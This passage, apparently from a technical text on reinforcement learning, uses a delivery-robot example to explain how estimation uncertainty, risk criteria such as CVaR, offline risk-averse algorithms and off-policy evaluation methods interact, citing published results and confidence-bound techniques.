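To apply a risk criterion, we first have to estimate the return distribution. Suppose the delivery robot has another policy, "ramp", that takes it down a loading ramp. The return is −50 if the robot falls, which happens with probability $p$, and 10 otherwise. The robot makes thirty trips without a fall, so its engineer estimates that $p=0$. Under that estimate, the 5% CVaR of "ramp" is 10, which is better than the 7 of "slow". But if $p$ is really 0.04, the true CVaR is −38, and the robot would still make thirty trips without a fall about 29% of the time.

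### Why variance barely registers ignorance

Suppose that before the first trip, $p$ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.04. The law of total variance, used earlier to split the variance at the first step of an episode, also separates outcome randomness from uncertainty about $p$. With $p=0$, the mean is 10 and the variance is zero. With $p=0.04$, the mean is 7.6 and the variance is 138.24. Outcome randomness contributes the average of the two variances, 69.12, and uncertainty about $p$ contributes the variance of the two means, 1.44. Uncertainty about $p$ therefore accounts for only 2% of the total variance, 70.56, even though the 5% CVaR is 10 if $p=0$ and −38 if $p=0.04$.

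So a variance penalty is a poor substitute for a penalty on ignorance. With λ = 0.1, it deducts 7.06 points from "ramp", of which only 0.14 are for not knowing $p$. Variance can even increase when ignorance decreases. Once the robot falls, its owner knows that $p=0.04$, which removes the ignorance but almost doubles the variance, to 138.24.

A policy that everybody knows to fall on exactly 2% of trips would have the same distribution for a single trip, and so the same score under every criterion. The difference appears over many trips. The total return of $n$ trips down the ramp has variance

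$$69.12\,n+1.44\,n^2 .$$

Luck averages out over many trips, but a bad value of $p$ affects every trip. The second term, which comes from uncertainty about $p$, overtakes the first after 48 trips and makes up 95% of the variance over a thousand trips. This uncertainty therefore matters far more to the owner of a fleet than the score of a single trip suggests.

### How an agent can estimate what it doesn't know

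The textbook method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. After thirty trips without a fall, the probability that $p=0.04$ drops from 50% to 23%, and the expected rate of falls is 0.9%. These results depend heavily on the prior. With a uniform prior over $p$ from 0 to 1, the expected rate after the same thirty trips would be 3.1%.

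Nobody can compute an exact posterior for a large neural network, so researchers approximate it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" pointed to two approximations in 2016. Osband and colleagues used a bootstrapped ensemble, a set of value estimators that each learn from a different random resample of the data. Where their estimates differ, the agent has reason to doubt them. Gal and Ghahramani used dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of a network. They left it on after training, ran the network many times and used the spread of its outputs as the measure of uncertainty. This takes little compute because it requires only one network. Osband objected that with a fixed dropout rate the spread need not shrink as data accumulate, though an estimate of ignorance should.

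Ensembles remain in use. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, train several networks to predict the next state and reward. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train ten critics that each predict the whole return distribution.

An uncertainty estimate is well calibrated if, for example, its 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time. Ensembles don't guarantee this, and they can be poorly calibrated when disasters are rare. If the engineer resamples thirty clean trips, no resample will contain a fall, so every member of the ensemble will estimate $p=0$ and the ensemble will show no uncertainty. The Bayesian owner still gives $p=0.04$ a 23% chance. Even if the log contains one fall in thirty trips, about 36% of the members will be trained on resamples that leave it out.

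In practice, researchers treat the spread as a relative signal and set its weight by trial and error. Iwaki and Osogami tested five multipliers between 0.1 and 0.9 and found that 0.5 worked best. A weight chosen this way can improve a policy, but it does not provide a reliable probability.

### Putting the doubt into the objective

The simplest approach is to maximise a lower bound on value, which is the estimate minus some multiple of its uncertainty. Averaged over the two hypotheses, the mean return of "ramp" is 8.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 7.6, so the owner would still choose "ramp" over "slow", at 7.5, and might see a fall on one trip in 25. A lower bound on the mean protects against ignorance but not against outcome randomness. A risk-averse owner needs a lower bound on CVaR instead. (Importance weights on logged episodes can also supply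 lower bounds.)

Another approach applies a risk criterion to the posterior. Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, work with losses. In terms of scores, their objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\rho_{\theta\sim\mu}\bigl[S(\pi,\theta)\bigr],$$

where θ describes a possible environment, μ is the posterior, $S$ is the policy's score in that environment and ρ is a coherent risk criterion. If ρ is CVaR, the program draws environments from the posterior, scores the policy in each and follows the average gradient from the worst fraction α of them. There is no VaR to subtract here, unlike in the CVaR gradient over episodes, because the policy has no influence on which environments are plausible. In a second version, the agent gathers new data with its current policy and updates the posterior. They proved that its policies approach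 the best one for the true environment.

Robust methods instead take the worst case over a set of plausible environments, regardless of how likely each one is. The last option pools all the environments, weighted by their probabilities, and applies a single criterion to the mixture. The table compares these approaches on "ramp", with 5% CVaR as the score in each environment. The last column gives the number of trips without a fall that would raise the score above 7, the score of "slow".

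| Criterion for "ramp" | At the start | After 30 clean trips | Clean trips to beat "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of the pooled outcomes | −14 | −0.9 | 67 |
| Average over the worst half of the posterior | −38 | −11.8 | 85 |
| Worst plausible environment | −38 | −38 | no number is enough |

The worst case changes only when the designer decides that $p=0.04$ is no longer plausible, so the result depends on the designer's cutoff for plausibility. The posterior methods respond to evidence gradually, but their results depend on the prior instead.

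Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) note in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the link between CVaR and planning against an adversary extends to every coherent criterion. Optimising CVaR is therefore already a form of pessimism about the mean. But the adversary's limit depends on α and not on the amount of data, so it is no looser for an action that appears twice in the log than for one that appears a million times.

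Rigter and colleagues get around this by pooling an ensemble before applying the criterion. They show how this works when each member predicts a normal distribution for the next state. Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation of each prediction, which represents outcome randomness, and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation of the members' averages, which represents ignorance. If the value changes in proportion $K$ to the next state, then

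$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}=V-c_\alpha\,|K|\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2},$$

where $V$ is the value at the average prediction and $c_\alpha$ is about 1.75 for α = 0.1. Either kind of uncertainty lowers the score.

Because of the square root, a pooled criterion penalises ignorance least where outcomes are most random. With $K=1$, a disagreement of 1 between the members lowers the criterion by 1.75 points where outcomes are otherwise certain, but by only 0.28 where $\sigma_A$ is already 3. Similarly, the variance of "ramp" hardly reflected the doubt about $p$. An owner who wants to penalise ignorance equally everywhere needs a separate term for it.

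### The conflict with exploration

Exploration methods often favor actions with uncertain estimates, which a pessimistic agent avoids. An optimistic agent would add one standard deviation to the mean of "ramp", get 10 and try that action. The agent of Osband and colleagues picks one member of its ensemble at random for each episode and acts on that member's estimates, which leads it to try actions on which the members disagree.

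A robot that always takes "slow" learns nothing about the ramp, so it stays uncertain. If the ramp is in fact harmless, the robot gives up 2.5 points on every trip. But the robot needs 67 ramp trips without a fall before the pooled criterion favors "ramp", and if the chance of a fall is $p=0.04$ per trip, it has about a 94% chance of falling at least once in 67 trips.

In a simulator or on a padded ramp, the agent can seek out what it does not know while avoiding what it knows to be dangerous. This requires separate estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, because the agent must add a bonus for one and subtract a penalty for the other. On the real staircase, exploring can cause falls, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable in exchange for the information.

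Some algorithms encourage exploration with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting randomly. Moghimi and Ku warn that this can interfere with risk-sensitive training because the critic predicts the reward and the bonus together, so a CVaR of their sum treats the bonus as part of the return. They suggest estimating the two separately and applying the risk criterion only to the reward. Random actions also add randomness to outcomes, which is why Armengol Urpí and colleagues prefer deterministic policies for risk-averse agents.

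### Why unfamiliar actions look good in a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset and cannot explore, so it loses no information by being pessimistic. It also has a strong reason to be pessimistic, because the action with the highest estimated value is often one the critic has overestimated. Suppose ten unfamiliar actions are each worth 5, and the critic's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8.1, so an agent that picks the highest estimate will usually choose one of these actions over a familiar action whose value the critic correctly estimates as 6.

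An agent that could act would try the action, get 5 and correct its estimate, but an offline agent can't, so the error stays. The error also spreads to earlier actions, because the critic uses its estimate for the next action as part of the target for the previous one. *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Jayaraman and Bastani, 2021) compared critics' predictions with simulated runs of the same policies. On one walking task, a critic from an earlier risk-averse method predicted an average return of about 770,000, but the runs averaged 118.

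Estimates of the tail are more uncertain than estimates of the mean. Iwaki and Osogami show that the error in an estimated quantile grows as the probability density around it shrinks, and density is low in the tails. For plain samples from a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is about three times as uncertain as the median.

The other reason is the division by α. *RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) bounds how much CVaR can change when a policy departs from the behaviour policy. For a single decision whose possible scores span 60 points, two policies that differ on 1% of their choices can differ by at most 0.6 in mean score, but by up to 12 in 5% CVaR, which is 0.6 divided by 0.05.

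### Staying close to the logged actions

Armengol Urpí and colleagues built the first fully offline risk-averse algorithm, O-RAAC (later papers write ORAAC). One network learns to imitate the logged actions, and a second adds a small, bounded change to each imitated action. A distributional critic estimates the CVaR of the changed action, and the second network is trained to improve that estimate.

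The tests of ORAAC used simulated running robots with added random penalties. The half-cheetah, for example, had a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step above a speed limit, to represent a breakdown. On data from a half-trained agent, ORAAC reached a 10% CVaR of 214 and a mean of 331, while a version that maximised the mean reached a CVaR of 66 and a mean of 341. Without the imitation network, the CVaR was −55, because the agent relied on its critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions, and risk aversion helped little when those estimates were unreliable.

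Imitation helps less when the data are poor. In a navigation task from Ma and colleagues, a zone on the way to the goal had a small chance of a large penalty, and the data came from a risk-neutral agent that often crossed it. ORAAC also crossed it, and its 10% CVaR (−64) was worse than that of the agent that produced the data (−50).

Fukazawa and colleagues found a geometric weakness as well. Suppose the logged robots pass a pillar either on the left or on the right. A small change to an action near the edge of one group can land between the groups, where there are no data, and further training of the change does not necessarily remove the problem. Their own method, RAMAC, applies the imitation penalty to the finished policy instead of to a starting point. The policy is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an action step by step and can represent several separate groups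 of good actions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{imitation}}-\eta\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha ,$$

where η sets how much risk counts.

They also counted the actions that lay unusually far from anything in the data. RAMAC took such actions about 1% of the time on three robot tasks. ORAAC's rates were 29%, 6% and 12%, and using a diffusion model for its imitation step raised them to 35%, 19% and 23%. That changing the imitation model did not lower the rates supports the geometric explanation.

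### Lowering the estimates instead

Ma and colleagues developed CODAC, which makes the critic pessimistic instead of constraining the policy. A penalty lowers every quantile of the predicted return for actions that are rare in the data. They proved that if the penalty is large enough, then with high probability no estimated quantile exceeds the true one. The same then holds for any weighted average of quantiles with non-negative weights, including the mean and CVaR.

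The theorem needs strong assumptions. The critic must store each distribution exactly rather than approximate it with a neural network, and the density of returns must stay above some minimum ζ over the whole range. The robot's returns violate the second assumption because none fall between −50 and 6. The allowance for error is also large. With 10 states, 2 actions, 1,000 observations of each action in each state and 95% confidence, the allowance is about $0.61/\zeta$. If returns span 60 points, ζ is at most 1/60, so the penalty has to cover at least 36 points at every step.

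The trained critics were pessimistic in practice too. On one dataset, CODAC's critic predicted a mean of 40 and a 10% CVaR of −128, while the policy's actual figures were 370 and 265. Estimates that low can still rank actions usefully, but an owner can learn little from them about how the policy will perform. CODAC did very well in the navigation task. It never entered the dangerous zone and had a CVaR of −15, although no policy in the data behaved that way.

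CODAC lowers all the quantiles of an action's estimated return by the same amount. Iwaki and Osogami argue that a reduction large enough for the tails is too pessimistic for the middle of the distribution. Their alternative, distorted distributional evaluation, lowers each quantile in proportion to how much ten critics disagree about it. In an inventory-management simulation, it learned more steadily than CODAC and ended with a better mean and 10% CVaR. This result comes from a single task. The bound that motivates the method also depends on an unknown density, and the method uses the critics' disagreement as a proxy for it.

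### Learning from a pessimistic simulator

Rigter and colleagues' algorithm, 1R2R, learns an ensemble of models from the data to use as a simulator. Starting from a logged state, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble and continues from one of the worst. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on these pessimistic runs together with the real data. Because 1R2R picks a bad next state at every step, it optimizes nested CVaR, even though the tests measure static CVaR.

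Two experiments separate the effects of the method's risk aversion and its ensemble. Standard robot benchmarks have no random outcomes, so any benefit from caution there must come from avoiding situations the agent knows little about. With data from random behaviour, training on two of the three robots diverged when the researchers removed either the risk aversion or the ensemble. In a currency-exchange task with random prices, removing the ensemble lowered the 10% CVaR only from 64 to 61, while removing the risk aversion lowered it to 31. The same mechanism can therefore guard against both the agent's ignorance and random outcomes, but which of these matters depends on the task.

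1R2R did worse on datasets that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour. On the walking robot with strong random pushes, its CVaR was 11, compared with 60 for TD3+BC, a simple method that maximises the mean and imitates the data.

### What the comparisons show

The table gives the 10% CVaR from three sets of experiments. The currency and HIV scores are on a normalised scale, and the others are raw returns. "Mixed skill" data combine mediocre and expert behaviour, and "replay" data come from an agent's training history. A dash means the researchers did not report a result for that method on that task.

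| Task | Tested by | ORAAC | CODAC | 1R2R | RAMAC | Best risk-neutral method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Ma and colleagues | −64 | −15 | – | – | −43 |
| Currency exchange | Rigter and colleagues | 0 | 68 | 64 | – | 55 |
| HIV treatment | Rigter and colleagues | 0.5 | 27 | 54 | – | 53 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed skill | Fukazawa and colleagues | 743 | −0.1 | – | 805 | 754 |
| Walker, mixed skill | Fukazawa and colleagues | 359 | −44 | – | 573 | 468 |
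| Hopper, mixed skill | Fukazawa and colleagues | 375 | −151 | – | 801 | −9 |
| Half-cheetah, replay | Fukazawa and colleagues | −34 | −1 | – | 279 | 225 |
| Walker, replay | Fukazawa and colleagues | −204 | −53 | – | 145 | 48 |
| Hopper, replay | Fukazawa and colleagues | −129 | −160 | – | −8 | −51 |

In each set, the paper's own method ranks first or close to it. The last column is more informative, showing that a good risk-neutral method often has a better tail than a risk-averse method that handles unfamiliar actions less well. On the HIV task, the risk-neutral RAMBO, which also trains in a pessimistic learned simulator, nearly matched 1R2R. Much of the gain in these tests therefore comes from handling the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates, and only part from CVaR.

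Scores from different papers cannot be combined. Fukazawa and colleagues report a CVaR of −160 for CODAC on the hopper's replay data, while the paper that introduced CODAC reports about 1,450 on nominally the same task. Differences in data, settings or code can evidently outweigh differences between the methods.

Moghimi and Ku applied static risk criteria to fixed datasets, again with a penalty for straying from the logged actions. On the HIV task, their best method had a 10% CVaR of 44, compared with 37 for the risk-neutral algorithm it extends, 11 for CODAC and 2 for ORAAC. On the hopper task, the risk criterion lowered the 20% CVaR from 57 to 43, and another risk-neutral method reached 67. They suggest that noisy estimates of the low quantiles caused the drop. Putting more weight on the tail also means relying more on the part of the distribution that the critic estimates least reliably.

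Their investment test shows how the log limits what an agent can learn. The agent divided money between an American share fund, a gold fund and cash, and learned from the records of an aggressive trader. On later market data, the weighting that best limited losses cut the largest fall in the portfolio's value from about 24% to 15%. Splitting the money equally and leaving the split alone would have cut it to 3.6%. The records contained no such cautious behaviour, so a method that stays close to its data could not learn it.

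All of these methods have settings that control how pessimistic they are. Ma and colleagues chose theirs by running candidate policies in the environment. Rigter and colleagues did the same, separately for each dataset. This is harmless in a simulator, but an owner who uses offline learning because a trial run might break the robot has to choose both the settings and the policy from the logged data.

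## Estimating a new policy's average return from old data

Running a policy to find out how often it fails means letting the failures happen. If the delivery robot falls on 2% of trips, its owner needs 149 trips for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. For a disaster with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the owner needs 2,995 trips. In both cases, the owner should expect about three failures during the test. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, add that a trial can also be unethical or illegal.

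Off-policy evaluation still needs some disasters in the log, but the owner can pool years of records from many robots, and reusing a recorded fall does no further damage. Most research on off-policy evaluation is about estimating the target policy's average return.

### Reweighting the logged episodes

Suppose the robot spent the past year choosing its route at random, taking the staircase on 10% of trips and the corridor on the rest. Its owner wants to estimate the mean return of "fast", which always takes the staircase. Staircase trips are a tenth as common in the log as they would be under "fast", so each should count ten times, and corridor trips should count zero times because "fast" never takes the corridor.

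The general rule comes from the probability of a trajectory τ, the full sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode. Under a policy π, it is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=P(S_0)\prod_t \pi(A_t\mid S_t)\,P(R_t,S_{t+1}\mid S_t,A_t).$$

The importance weight is this probability under the target policy π divided by the same probability under the behaviour policy $b$. The environment's own probabilities appear in both and cancel, which leaves

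$$w(\tau)=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(A_t\mid S_t)}{b(A_t\mid S_t)}.$$

The owner can therefore compute the weight without knowing how slippery the stairs are. Multiplying an episode's return by its weight gives the importance-weighted return, and the estimate is the average of these over the log. It is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over all the logs that might have been collected:

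$$E_b[wZ]=\sum_\tau p_b(\tau)\,\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}\,Z(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\,Z(\tau)=E_\pi[Z].$$

For the robot, 10% of trips have a weight of 10 and a mean return of 8.48, and the rest have a weight of zero, so the weighted average is 8.48, the correct value. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. With 1,000 logged trips, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is about 1.16, compared with 0.27 for 1,000 live trips of "fast".

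### What the log must contain

The proof requires coverage, meaning that in any situation the behaviour policy must have had some chance of taking each action the target policy might take. If the robot had never used the staircase, every weight would be zero and so would the estimate, however good or bad "fast" might be. Thomas (2015) proves in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when returns are never negative, missing coverage can only lower the expected estimate, so the error is on the cautious side. An owner can ensure that returns are never negative by rescaling them so that the worst possible one is zero.

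The old data only needs to cover the paths that the target policy would follow. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this makes evaluating a policy easier than finding the best one, because finding the best one also requires data on the best policy's paths.

The owner also needs the probability that the behaviour policy assigned to each logged action. A program can record it, but a doctor or a human driver cannot, so people usually estimate it from the log, for example as the share of visits to a state in which the action was taken. This fails if the choice depended on something missing from the log. If a dispatcher sent the robot up the stairs only on dry days and the log omits the weather, the logged staircase trips will be safer than those "fast" would make, and no weight computed from the log can correct that.

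Jiang and Li add a third condition, that the target policy must not depend on the episodes used to evaluate it. A policy tuned on those episodes will fit their chance outcomes, so its estimated return will be too high. They recommend splitting the data, using one part to build the policy and the other to evaluate it.

### How weights grow with the length of an episode

The robot makes one choice per trip, so its weights are only 0 or 10. In a longer episode, the weight is the product of the ratios for each action. If the target policy is twice as likely as the behaviour policy to take each of 20 logged actions, the weight is 2 to the power of 20, or about a million.

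Small differences also add up. Suppose the behaviour policy picks evenly between two actions at every step and the target policy picks one of them with probability 0.6. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. The effective sample size measures the damage:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals the number of episodes if all the weights are the same, and 1 if a single episode has all the weight. The robot's 1,000 trips have an effective sample size of 100, the number of staircase trips. In the two-action example, a log of 1,000 episodes has an effective sample size of about 456 if each episode lasts 20 steps, and about 20 if each lasts 100 steps. At 200 steps, one or a few episodes would usually dominate the estimate.

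Thomas illustrates this in a gridworld, a small maze of squares with episodes of up to 100 steps. The behaviour policy moved at random and the target policy was considerably better, with a mean return of 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 500,000 logged episodes, the importance-weighted returns also averaged 0.900, but about 70% of them were close to zero and the largest was 68. An estimate from only a few episodes would therefore usually be much too low and occasionally far too high, even though the estimator is unbiased.

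In a harder case, he evaluated a near-optimal policy with a log from a mediocre one. A single trajectory made up about half of the target policy's episodes, but its probability under the behaviour policy was about 10⁻⁴⁷. It never appeared in the log, so the estimate stayed far below the true mean of 0.97. The effective sample size can miss this problem because it is calculated only from the weights in the log. The average weight is a better warning sign. It should be close to 1, and a value well below 1 suggests that important trajectories are missing.

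### Other ways to estimate the mean

| Estimator | What it does | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | weights each whole return | none, given coverage | can grow exponentially with episode length |
| Weighted importance sampling | divides by the sum of the weights | some, shrinking with more data | usually much lower, but can still grow exponentially |
| Per-decision importance sampling | weights each reward separately | none, given coverage | often lower, but can still grow exponentially |
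| Learned model | simulates the target policy | as large as the model's errors | low |
| Doubly robust | corrects a model with weighted data | none, if the action probabilities are known | low if the model is good |
| Marginalised weights | weights states instead of trajectories | from errors in the estimated weights | avoids the product over steps |

Weighted importance sampling is the simplest change. It replaces the number of episodes in the denominator with the total weight:

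$$\frac{\sum_i w_i Z_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The result is a weighted average of observed returns, so it always lies within their range. For the robot, it is the average over staircase trips, and the standard error falls from 1.16 to 0.84. The bias is easiest to see when the log has a single episode, because the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return, which reflects the behaviour policy rather than the target policy.

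Weighted importance sampling can be less accurate than ordinary importance sampling when the behaviour policy never produces some of the target policy's outcomes. In an example from Thomas, the target policy produces returns of 0 and 1 equally often, but the behaviour policy only produces 1. The weighted estimate converges to 1, twice the true mean. The ordinary estimate converges to 0.5, which is correct because the missing return of 0 adds nothing to the mean. A weighted estimate can therefore be too high when a disaster is missing from the log.

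Because a reward cannot depend on later actions, per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, which leaves out the noise from later ratios. On the same 500,000 gridworld episodes, the largest single estimate fell from 68 to 1.6. Per-decision sampling can be combined with normalised weights, but Thomas found that a version published in 2000 does not converge to the right answer. Even when the two policies are identical, it can converge to the true mean divided by the number of steps. His corrected version normalises the weights separately at each step.

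A learned model can be used to evaluate a policy without importance weights. This method estimates the probabilities of next states and rewards from the log, then computes the target policy's average return in the resulting model. The model can combine parts of different episodes into a path that no logged episode followed in full. This works very well when there are few states and plenty of data on each action. In larger problems the model has to generalise to situations that are not in the log, and Jiang and Li warn that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

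The doubly robust estimator of Jiang and Li starts from a model's prediction and uses weighted data to correct it. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the predicted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat V(s)$ the average of those predictions over the target policy's actions, and $\rho_t$ the ratio of action probabilities at step $t$. Working backwards from the end of an episode, the estimate is

$$G_t=\hat V(S_t)+\rho_t\bigl(R_t+\gamma G_{t+1}-\hat Q(S_t,A_t)\bigr).$$

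The correction is the difference between the observed outcome and the model's prediction. The average of $\rho_t\hat Q$ over the behaviour policy's choices equals $\hat V$, so the model's predictions cancel and the estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong. Unbiasedness requires known action probabilities and a model fitted on separate data. Setting $\hat Q$ to zero gives per-decision importance sampling.

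Suppose the robot's model was built from data without falls or delays and predicts a return of 10 for the staircase. A corridor trip or a clean staircase trip then contributes 10, a delayed trip −30 and a fall −590. These average 8.48, so using the logged returns corrects the model's overestimate. The standard error is 0.85 for 1,000 logged trips. A perfect model would reduce it only to 0.84, because knowing the average return doesn't help to predict which trips end in a fall. Jiang and Li prove this limit in general. A good model removes the noise from the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but randomness in rewards and transitions remains, and the weights magnify it.

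The name "doubly robust" comes from the method's wider use in statistics, where the action probabilities may have to be estimated as well as the returns. It still converges to the right answer if either estimate is sound.

Marginalised weights attack the product itself. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) give the example of states arranged in a circle. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise and the target policy usually moves anticlockwise, with the same probability. Trajectory weights become extreme over a long run, yet both policies spend equal time in every state. The average reward per step therefore needs only a weight for the state and a weight for the current action:

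$$E_\pi[R]=E_b\!\left[\frac{d_\pi(S)}{d_b(S)}\,\frac{\pi(A\mid S)}{b(A\mid S)}\,R\right],$$

where $d(S)$ is the long-run share of time a policy spends in state $S$. On the circle, the first ratio is always 1.

In most problems that ratio is unknown. Liu and colleagues estimate it using the fact that, in the long run, the target policy must enter each state as often as it leaves. They look for state weights that make the logged transitions satisfy this balance condition, and train a second function to find where the condition fails. The estimate is biased if the chosen family of functions can't represent the true ratio. Unlike trajectory weights, the method also requires the recorded state to contain everything that affects what happens next. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a value estimate, so that the answer is accurate if either the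 ratio or the value estimate is.

In theory, the number of episodes needed doesn't have to grow exponentially with episode length if the problem has enough structure. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) assumes good coverage and returns that depend linearly on known features. The number of episodes it requires grows with the seventh power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the requirement by about 128. For very long episodes, this is far fewer than exponential growth would require, but it is still a large number.

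### A lower bound with a stated probability

A single estimate doesn't tell the owner how wrong it might be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, set out to compute a confidence lower bound, a number that the target policy's mean return exceeds with, for example, 95% probability. They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and write $X_i$ for the importance-weighted return of episode $i$. Since the $X_i$ average to the true mean μ, a standard inequality for averages should apply. Hoeffding's inequality, the best known, holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

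$$\mu\ge\bar X-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar X$ is the sample average and $b$ is now the largest value that $X$ could take. The trouble is the size of $b$. In a test with episodes of just 20 steps, it was more than a billion, though the largest value among 100,000 episodes was about 316. The square root is about 0.004 for that many episodes, so the inequality subtracts several million from an average that should be below 1.

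The empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample variance and divides $b$ by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. If $b$ is a billion and $n$ is 100,000, $b/n$ is still 10,000. Anderson's inequality depends only on the largest value observed, but it tends to be loose when the data have no long tail, and it requires every episode to come from the same behaviour policy.

Thomas and colleagues cap the large values. They replace each $X_i$ with $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ for some threshold $c$. Capping can only lower the mean, so any lower bound on the mean of $Y$ is also a lower bound on μ. And because $Y$ never exceeds $c$, the enormous $b$ drops out. Applying the empirical Bernstein inequality to the capped values gives

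$$\mu\ge\bar Y-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of $Y$. With $c=100$, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 episodes, the middle term is less than 0.01. The same trick would not give an upper bound, since capping hides exactly the values that could push the mean up.

A threshold that is too high brings back the original problem, and one that is too low removes much of the mean. The researchers can't try many thresholds on the same data and keep the best result, because the highest of many bounds would be too high more than 5% of the time. They therefore use one twentieth of the episodes to predict which threshold $c$ will give the best bound, and compute the bound from the rest. They call this ad hoc, and chose the split based on preliminary experiments. A poor choice of $c$ loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

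The test with 20 steps was a simplified version of mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak engine has to rock a car out of a valley. The target policy was a modest improvement on the behaviour policy. From 100,000 logged episodes, the sample mean was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds were as follows:

| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Capped values (Thomas and colleagues) | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
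| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Everyone knew beforehand that the mean was at least 0, so the last two bounds are valid but useless.

Their second study simulated advertising on a Fortune 50 company's website, using a simulator fitted to real visitor data. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor, and visitors clicked on only 0.38% of the advertisements shown. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, which the researchers could check by running both in the simulator.

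With 2 million logged episodes, the 95% lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the old policy's mean. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. The site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so the company could realistically collect 2 million episodes, but a delivery robot making twenty trips a day would need 274 years to do so.

Per-decision weights can reduce the amount of data required. In a version of the advertising test in his thesis, Thomas used them with the capped bound on 100,000 episodes. The resulting lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, above the old policy's observed rate of 0.432%.

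### Narrower intervals, and when they fail

Bounds of this kind are guaranteed for any number of episodes, but they are loose. Thomas drew samples from a skewed distribution resembling importance-weighted returns and computed 95% lower bounds a million times for various sample sizes. The capped bound was never too high, although the stated confidence allowed it to be too high 5% of the time. A form of the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on random resamples of the data, gives a tighter bound but only an approximate guarantee. Its bound was too high slightly more than 5% of the time.

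Much of the later work uses approximate methods. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, note that resampling whole episodes works, while resampling single steps can misjudge the error because it ignores how the steps of an episode depend on each other. Their method fits a model to the log and uses it to generate many artificial logs under the behaviour policy. It then estimates the target policy's mean return from each one, and the spread of the estimates gives the interval. In a small task with changing transition probabilities and 100 logged episodes, their 95% intervals had an average width of 1.36, compared with 1.53 for resampling episodes. The two methods' intervals contained the true mean about equally often.

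The second task is closer to the robot's problem. An agent walks along a cliff, loses 1 point per step and 50 for falling off, and sometimes slips in a random direction. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true mean in 100 repetitions, and the intervals' average width.

| Logged episodes | Resampling episodes | Model-based bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93%, width 944 | 72%, width 687 |
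| 100 | 99%, width 67 | 86%, width 96 |
| 200 | 94%, width 5.6 | 88%, width 5.6 |
| 500 | 93%, width 3.5 | 95%, width 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94%, width 2.5 | 94%, width 2.5 |

The two methods perform equally well with 500 episodes or more. With fewer, the newer method is overconfident, and its 95% intervals can miss the true average return more than a quarter of the time. Such intervals could do more harm than ones that are obviously too wide to use. The method is proven to give correct intervals only in the limit of infinitely many episodes.

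Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, tried to narrow the intervals with synthetic episodes from a learned model. Their estimator, DR-PPI, averages the synthetic returns and then adds the average gap between the weighted real returns and the model's predictions. They tested it on three simulators and on hospital records of patients who received potassium. In the hospital test, they used data from patients on lower doses to estimate the average return of a higher dosage, and calculated the true mean from the outcomes of patients who had received that higher dosage.

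| Task | True mean | Model's estimate | Width, importance sampling | Width, synthetic data without correction | Width, doubly robust | Width, DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −429 | −101 | 1,930 | 55 (missed) | 2,744 | 1,918 |
| Sepsis | −0.56 | −0.40 | 1.58 | 0.008 (missed) | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Half-cheetah robot | 1,976 | 1,424 | 282 | 152 (missed) | 5.5 × 10³¹ | 282 |
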